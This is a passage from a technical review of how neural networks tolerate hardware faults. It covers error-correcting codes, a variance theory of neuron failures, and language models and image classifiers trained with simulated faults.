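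Copies and codes also differ in how much redundancy they need. Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks* that averaging N copies of a noisy neuron reduces the noise only by a factor of √N. A tenfold reduction therefore takes 100 copies. They studied a code based on grid cells, which help mammals keep track of their position. Each group of these cells fires at regular distances, with a spacing different from the other groups', so it encodes the position as a kind of remainder. By their formula, doubling the number of spacings cuts an error rate of 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

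Zlokapa and colleagues proved that a network built around this code can compute with as few errors as desired if noise and connection failures stay below certain thresholds. The proof holds even though the neurons that correct errors are faulty too. But it concerns networks designed to use such codes and does not show that ordinary training produces them.

### Why a slow decline is weak evidence

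*The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) describes two simple networks that show the problem. Each has n neurons. A neuron normally outputs 1, but with probability p it fails and outputs 0. One network outputs the average of its neurons, while the other outputs only the first neuron's value.

Both networks have an average output of 1 − p, so their mean curves are the same straight line. With 1,000 neurons and a failure rate of 1%, both average 0.99. The averaging network outputs about 0.99 in every trial, with a standard deviation of 0.003. The other network outputs 1 in 99% of trials and 0 in the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.1. To tell which network spreads its computation across many neurons, one has to look at the scatter between trials.

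Masking can also produce a flat start and a slow decline, even when the critical bits have no backup, as in the critical-hit model. Hoang, Hanif and Shafique (2019) saw a flat start when they flipped bits in the weights of AlexNet. Their explanation in *FT-ClipAct* is that, at low fault rates, faults probably miss the critical bits or are masked inside the network.

Their individual runs support this. AlexNet scored 72.8% on a ten-class test without faults. Its worst run scored 41.93% at a fault rate of 10^−8 and 13.66%, close to chance, at 5 × 10^−8. Each fault rate had 50 runs, so a single run at 13.66% lowers the mean by only about 1.2 percentage points. A plot of the mean could look almost flat at a fault rate that sometimes reduces accuracy to near chance.

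Some masking comes from redundancy, as when many correct terms in a sum outweigh a wrong one, but flips in low mantissa bits are harmless because they barely change the value. An engineer therefore can't measure redundancy by counting masked faults without also recording why each one was harmless.

Even a flat start on a linear axis doesn't prove that a network has backups, because small errors adding up can also cause it. To test for backups directly, an engineer can remove the parts that seem spare and repeat the fault test. Removing backups should make the network fail at lower fault rates without changing its accuracy when there are no faults, while removing unused parts should leave the whole curve of accuracy against fault rate unchanged.

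### A theory of failing neurons

El-Mhamdi and colleagues worked out how much random neuron failures should change a network's output. In their model, neurons fail independently, and a failed neuron outputs zero. The theory makes three assumptions:

- The probability of failure p is small, at most about 0.0001 to 0.001.
- Each layer has at least about 100 neurons.
- As layers get wider, the network approaches a smooth, continuous version of itself in which neighbouring neurons do similar things. The first and second derivatives of this continuous network stay within fixed bounds.

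Let d_i be the estimated change in the output when neuron i fails, calculated from the slope of the output with respect to that neuron's value. If n neurons in one layer can fail, the error in the output has approximately

mean = p × (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_n)

variance = p × (d_1² + d_2² + … + d_n²)

The neglected terms are at most D_2 r² for the mean and D_12 r³ for the variance, where r = p + 1/n, D_2 bounds the second derivatives, and D_12 is the larger of the bounds on the first and second derivatives.

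Under the third assumption, each neuron's effect is proportional to 1/n. The sum of n such effects doesn't depend on n, while the sum of their squares is proportional to 1/n. Doubling the width of a layer therefore leaves the mean error unchanged but halves the variance, which makes the damage more predictable.

The theory also explains how a curve can start flat without copies. Training ends when small changes to the weights no longer lower the average loss. At that point, failures have no first-order effect on the average loss, and only the smaller neglected terms remain.

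How neurons are divided among layers also matters. Suppose 400 neurons are divided among four layers that are equally sensitive and equally likely to fail. With 100 neurons in each layer, the variance is proportional to 4/100, or 0.04. With three layers of 130 and one of 10, it is proportional to 3/130 + 1/10, or about 0.12, so the narrow layer triples the variance.

#### From variance to a guarantee

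A standard result called Chebyshev's inequality turns the mean and variance into a guarantee. The chance that the error exceeds a limit ε is at most

variance / (ε − mean)²

In the averaging network with 1,000 neurons and a failure rate of 0.001, the output falls by 0.001 on average, with a variance of about 10^−6. These figures guarantee that the chance of it falling by more than 0.01 is at most 1.2%. This bound is very loose, since the true chance is about one in 100 million because at least 11 neurons would have to fail when only one fails on average.

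To make it less likely that faults raise the loss past a set limit, El-Mhamdi and colleagues run several copies of the network and take the median of their outputs. If each copy exceeds the limit less than a third of the time, the chance that the median does so shrinks exponentially with the number of copies. For a digit recognizer with 500 neurons in its first layer, their method called for 20 copies to keep the chance of a loss increase above 0.009 to at most 1 in 100,000.

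#### Where the theory applies

The researchers tested their formulas on small digit recognizers of about 100 neurons, trained with different amounts of dropout, a method that switches off random neurons during training. The variance formula ranked 96.4% of the pairs of networks correctly by dropout rate, compared with 59.2% for the mean formula and about 50% for guessing. The networks lost 5% of their first-layer neurons in the test, at least 50 times the failure rate the theory assumes, so the variance formula may be useful outside the theory's limits.

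In another test, the variance fell as 1/n, as predicted, but the researchers had trained those networks with extra penalties to encourage the smoothness the theory needs. The 1/n rule is proven only for widths between 1/p and 1/p², or 1,000 to a million neurons at a failure rate p of 0.001. The researchers say a more complicated version removes this limit.

The proof doesn't cover networks with ReLU, because ReLU's slope is undefined at zero. It also doesn't cover bit flips that make a value enormous. Super weights violate the assumption that each neuron has a small effect, so widening a layer may not protect a language model that depends on a super weight.

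### Language models trained with faults

In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) trained language models with simulated faults and then tested them with the same kind of faults. Beyond a certain size, larger models lost a smaller share of their capacity. The researchers suggest the models had learned something like a distributed code.

They simulate a proposed chip that would save energy by running at a voltage too low for reliable arithmetic. The chip would carry remainders alongside each calculation, much as in the example with the number 8, and check them after every four multiply-and-add steps. If the check failed, the chip would discard those four products and continue from the previous total, so an arithmetic error of any size would remove only four terms from the sum.

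McCourt and colleagues imitated this in software by setting blocks of four elements to zero, each with probability p, for 17 values of p from 0 to 0.2. Every layer had faults, so the experiment varied the fault rate within layers but not the share of corrupted layers. Within each layer, the faults affected the large matrix products in the attention step and in the feed-forward network that follows it, which account for more than 99% of the arithmetic in large models. Everything else ran without faults, including normalization, residual connections and the final output step. Each text sequence got a new random pattern of faults, so the models couldn't adapt to one fixed pattern.

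The models came in 16 sizes, from 7.9 million to 930 million weights, and were based on Llama 2's design. The researchers trained two copies for each combination of size, fault rate and amount of training text. The project took 40,000 GPU-hours.

#### Effective capacity

McCourt and colleagues express the damage from faults as a reduction in effective model size. Suppose a model with N weights, trained and tested with faults, has the same loss as a fault-free model with η weights trained on the same amount of text. Then η is the faulty model's effective capacity, and η/N is the share of its weights that are useful. If a faulty model with 100 million weights only matches a fault-free one with 40 million, η/N is 40%.

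In a fault-free model, the part of the loss that depends on size falls as a power of N, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The faulty models needed an extra term. With n = ln(N / 40 million), the researchers fitted

loss = E + e^(α_0 − α_1 n − α_2 n²) + (a term that shrinks with more training text)

Here E is a floor that no amount of size or text can get below, and α_2 is zero without faults. As the fault rate rose, α_1 shrank, so small models gained less from each increase in size. At the same time α_2 grew, so the gain increased as the models got larger. With unlimited training text, the formula gives

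ln(η/N) = −c_0 − c_1 n + c_2 n²

as long as faults don't raise the floor E. The constant c_1 measures how much faults reduce α_1, and c_2 is proportional to α_2. The minus sign makes η/N fall at first, and the squared term eventually makes it rise again. With the invented values c_0 = 0.5, c_1 = 0.2 and c_2 = 0.05, the formula gives:

| Weights in the faulty model | η/N | Effective capacity |
|---|---|---|
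| 8 million | 95% | 7.6 million |
| 40 million | 61% | 24 million |
| 300 million | 50% | 149 million |
| 930 million | 53% | 493 million |
| 10 billion | 92% | 9.2 billion |
| 20 billion | 121% | 24 billion |

In this example, capacity is lowest near 300 million weights. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because in the last row it would make the faulty model better than a fault-free one of the same size.

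According to McCourt and colleagues, if repetition protected the models, η/N would fall steadily towards zero as they grew. With what coding theorists call a good code, the redundancy stays a fixed fraction of the whole, so η/N could level off above zero. The researchers therefore take the recovery as evidence of good codes. This evidence comes only from the models' losses, and nobody has yet found such a code in the weights, which the researchers have made public.

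Models learning to tolerate faults also needed more training text than fault-free ones to make the same progress, and the gap widened at higher fault rates and with longer training. At high fault rates, α_2 stopped growing while α_1 kept shrinking, which suggests a limit to how many faults the models can learn to handle.

#### Models trained without faults

Conventionally trained models did much worse under the same faults. McCourt and colleagues studied this by training a model with 50 million weights on eight amounts of text, the largest 100 times the smallest. With enough faults at test time, a model trained on more text could predict new text worse than one trained on less. They suggest a link to super weights, because other work has found that such outsized features become more common during training, but they did not test it.

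They separated the damage into a rise in temperature and scrambling. A higher temperature spreads the probabilities more evenly over the possible next word fragments. If two fragments have scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities are 88% and 12% at a temperature of 1, but 73% and 27% at a temperature of 2. Rescaling the scores would undo this. Scrambling changes the scores relative to one another in ways that no rescaling can repair. The conventional models showed both kinds of damage as soon as faults appeared. The models trained with faults kept a steady temperature and almost all their capacity until the fault rate exceeded the rate used in training.

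The researchers averaged the model's predictions for each piece of text over 1,000 fault patterns before measuring the temperature, so some of the apparent rise in temperature could come from confident predictions that disagree with one another. For example, if the model gave one fragment a 90% probability under half of the patterns and a different fragment 90% under the other half, the average would be split evenly between them. Measuring the temperature separately for each pattern would show how much of the rise comes from this disagreement.

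#### How far the results extend

The formula for η/N depends on whether faults raise the loss floor E. McCourt and colleagues could not measure whether they do, because their largest models were still far above the floor. They therefore fixed E at 1.55 for every fault rate. Suppose faults raise the floor to 1.60, and a fault-free model reaches that loss with 100 billion weights. Then no faulty model, however large, could match a fault-free one with more than 100 billion weights. A faulty model with 10 trillion weights would have an η/N of at most 1%.

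The claim that η/N stays above zero at any size, as long as faults are rare enough, is therefore a conjecture, as the researchers acknowledge. They estimate that testing it with about 100 billion weights would take roughly 100 million GPU-hours.

The recovery within the tested range is better supported, but the largest models also had the least training text for their size. The ten smallest sizes had up to 320 word fragments per weight, while the six largest had at most 20. The published curves show the fitted formula's predictions for unlimited text. The researchers also found the recovery in their raw data, but only after subtracting the fitted effect of the amount of text, so this check still relies on part of the formula.

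They also used conservative training settings because better tuning slightly improved the large models and disturbed the scaling pattern. If better tuning helps fault-free models more than faulty ones, some of the recovery could disappear.

Real hardware would also produce faults that the simulation leaves out. A check that uses remainders after division by 7, for example, misses any error that is a multiple of 7. Faults can also crash a program. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* injected one to eight faults at a time into the GPU instructions of six conventionally trained models, with 4,000 runs per model. The combined rate of crashes and wrong text rose with the number of faults. Training a model to tolerate missing terms would not prevent the crashes.

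### How protection changes the curve

Protection can improve a curve without adding redundancy. In the critical-hit model, making 90% of the critical bits harmless lets the network tolerate ten times the fault rate, which shifts the curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without changing its shape. Adding redundant copies shifts the curve and also makes the drop steeper. The plateau rises only if the network keeps some of its function at high fault rates. For example, with no limit on flips per weight, error correction with zeroing delayed LeNet's drop but left its plateau at chance.

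#### Clipping large activations

Hoang and colleagues protected their image classifiers by limiting the size of activations. They replaced ReLU with a function that outputs x when x is between 0 and a threshold T, and zero otherwise. This sets suspiciously large activations to zero rather than clipping them to T. For each layer, they started with the largest activation seen in normal use and searched for the threshold that gave the largest area under the plot of accuracy against fault rate.

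At a fault rate of 5 × 10^−7, the mean accuracy of AlexNet over 50 runs was 51.16% without clipping and 69.36% with it, compared with 72.8% without faults. Clipping recovered 84% of the lost accuracy. It also raised the fault rate at which accuracy began to fall. At 10^−8 and 5 × 10^−8, even the worst runs with clipping stayed close to the fault-free accuracy.

The study reports these gains as percentages, but they are percentage points. AlexNet's "18.19%" improvement is the difference between 69.36% and 51.16%, apart from rounding. On the same reading, clipping raised VGG-16's accuracy by 69.49 points at a fault rate of 5 × 10^−7 and by 68.92 points at 10^−5. VGG-16 scored 82.8% without faults, so at both rates it must have kept most of its accuracy with clipping and been close to the chance level of 10% without it.

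The best thresholds were always below the largest normal activation, so clipping also discards some correct values. The study gives no fault-free accuracy for the clipped networks. Clipping probably lowered AlexNet's fault-free accuracy only slightly, since its worst runs at the lowest fault rates were still near 72.8%.

#### Training with faults in one layer or all layers

Fault-aware training changes the weights instead of the activation function. Zahid, Gambardella and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, used it on image classifiers with very short number formats. Their main test fixed one output channel of one layer at a constant value, measured accuracy, and repeated this for every channel and every possible value. They tried two training methods. One put faults in all the chosen layers at once, and the other put them in a single layer during each pass through the training data. The results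 for a network with one-bit weights and activations were:

| Training | Fault rate in training | Fault-free accuracy | Worst accuracy with one faulty channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 84.57% | 50.83% |
| All layers faulty | 5% | 82.57% | 81.32% |
| One layer faulty at a time | 5% | 85.07% | 81.26% |
| One layer faulty at a time | 10% | 84.75% | 82.43% |
| One layer faulty at a time | 15% | 84.25% | 82.09% |

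Training with faults in all layers lowered fault-free accuracy by 2 percentage points, while training with faults in one layer at a time at the same rate did not lower it. The half-point gain in the third row may be due to chance, because the test has only 10,000 images. On ImageNet, a harder test with 1,000 kinds of object, training with faults in one layer at a time raised another network's worst accuracy from 22.80% to 49.92%. Its fault-free accuracy barely changed, from 54.16% to 54.19%.

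All these tests had only one faulty channel at a time, so they cover the far left of a degradation curve but not its slope or plateau. They show that training can make a critical channel much less critical. Training can also reduce the number of copies needed. In a network with two-bit weights and activations, keeping the error rate at or below 13.84% whichever channel failed would require triplicating 278 channels after standard training but only two after fault-aware training.

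The faults in training should match those expected in use. In another test, Zahid and colleagues held the same pixel at a fixed value in every channel of a layer. The worst accuracy of a network with one-bit weights and two-bit activations was 64.93% after standard training, 82.48% after training that dropped whole channels, and 86.55% after training with faulty pixels. Without faults, the three versions had accuracies of 87.46%, 88.50% and 88.06%, respectively.

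#### Training for many faults at once

*Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* covers more of the curve, because it raised the number of flipped bits from zero until accuracy reached its floor. With a 1% loss of accuracy allowed, fault-aware training let a small digit recognizer tolerate over 50% more faults and MobileNetV2 three times as many. Accuracy therefore began to drop at a higher number of faults, though the size of the shift depended on the network and the task.

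These gains apply only if the hardware protects the 32-bit parts of the calculation. Faults there made training unstable, so the researchers left them out of the comparison.

The study reports the same fault-free accuracy with and without fault-aware training. But it used the same number of faults in training as in testing, which implies that it trained a separate network for each point on the curve. The network tested with no faults would then also have been trained with none, so the matching accuracy would not show that fault-aware training preserves fault-free accuracy. To measure any loss, the researchers would have to train a network with many faults and test it with none, as Zahid and colleagues did.
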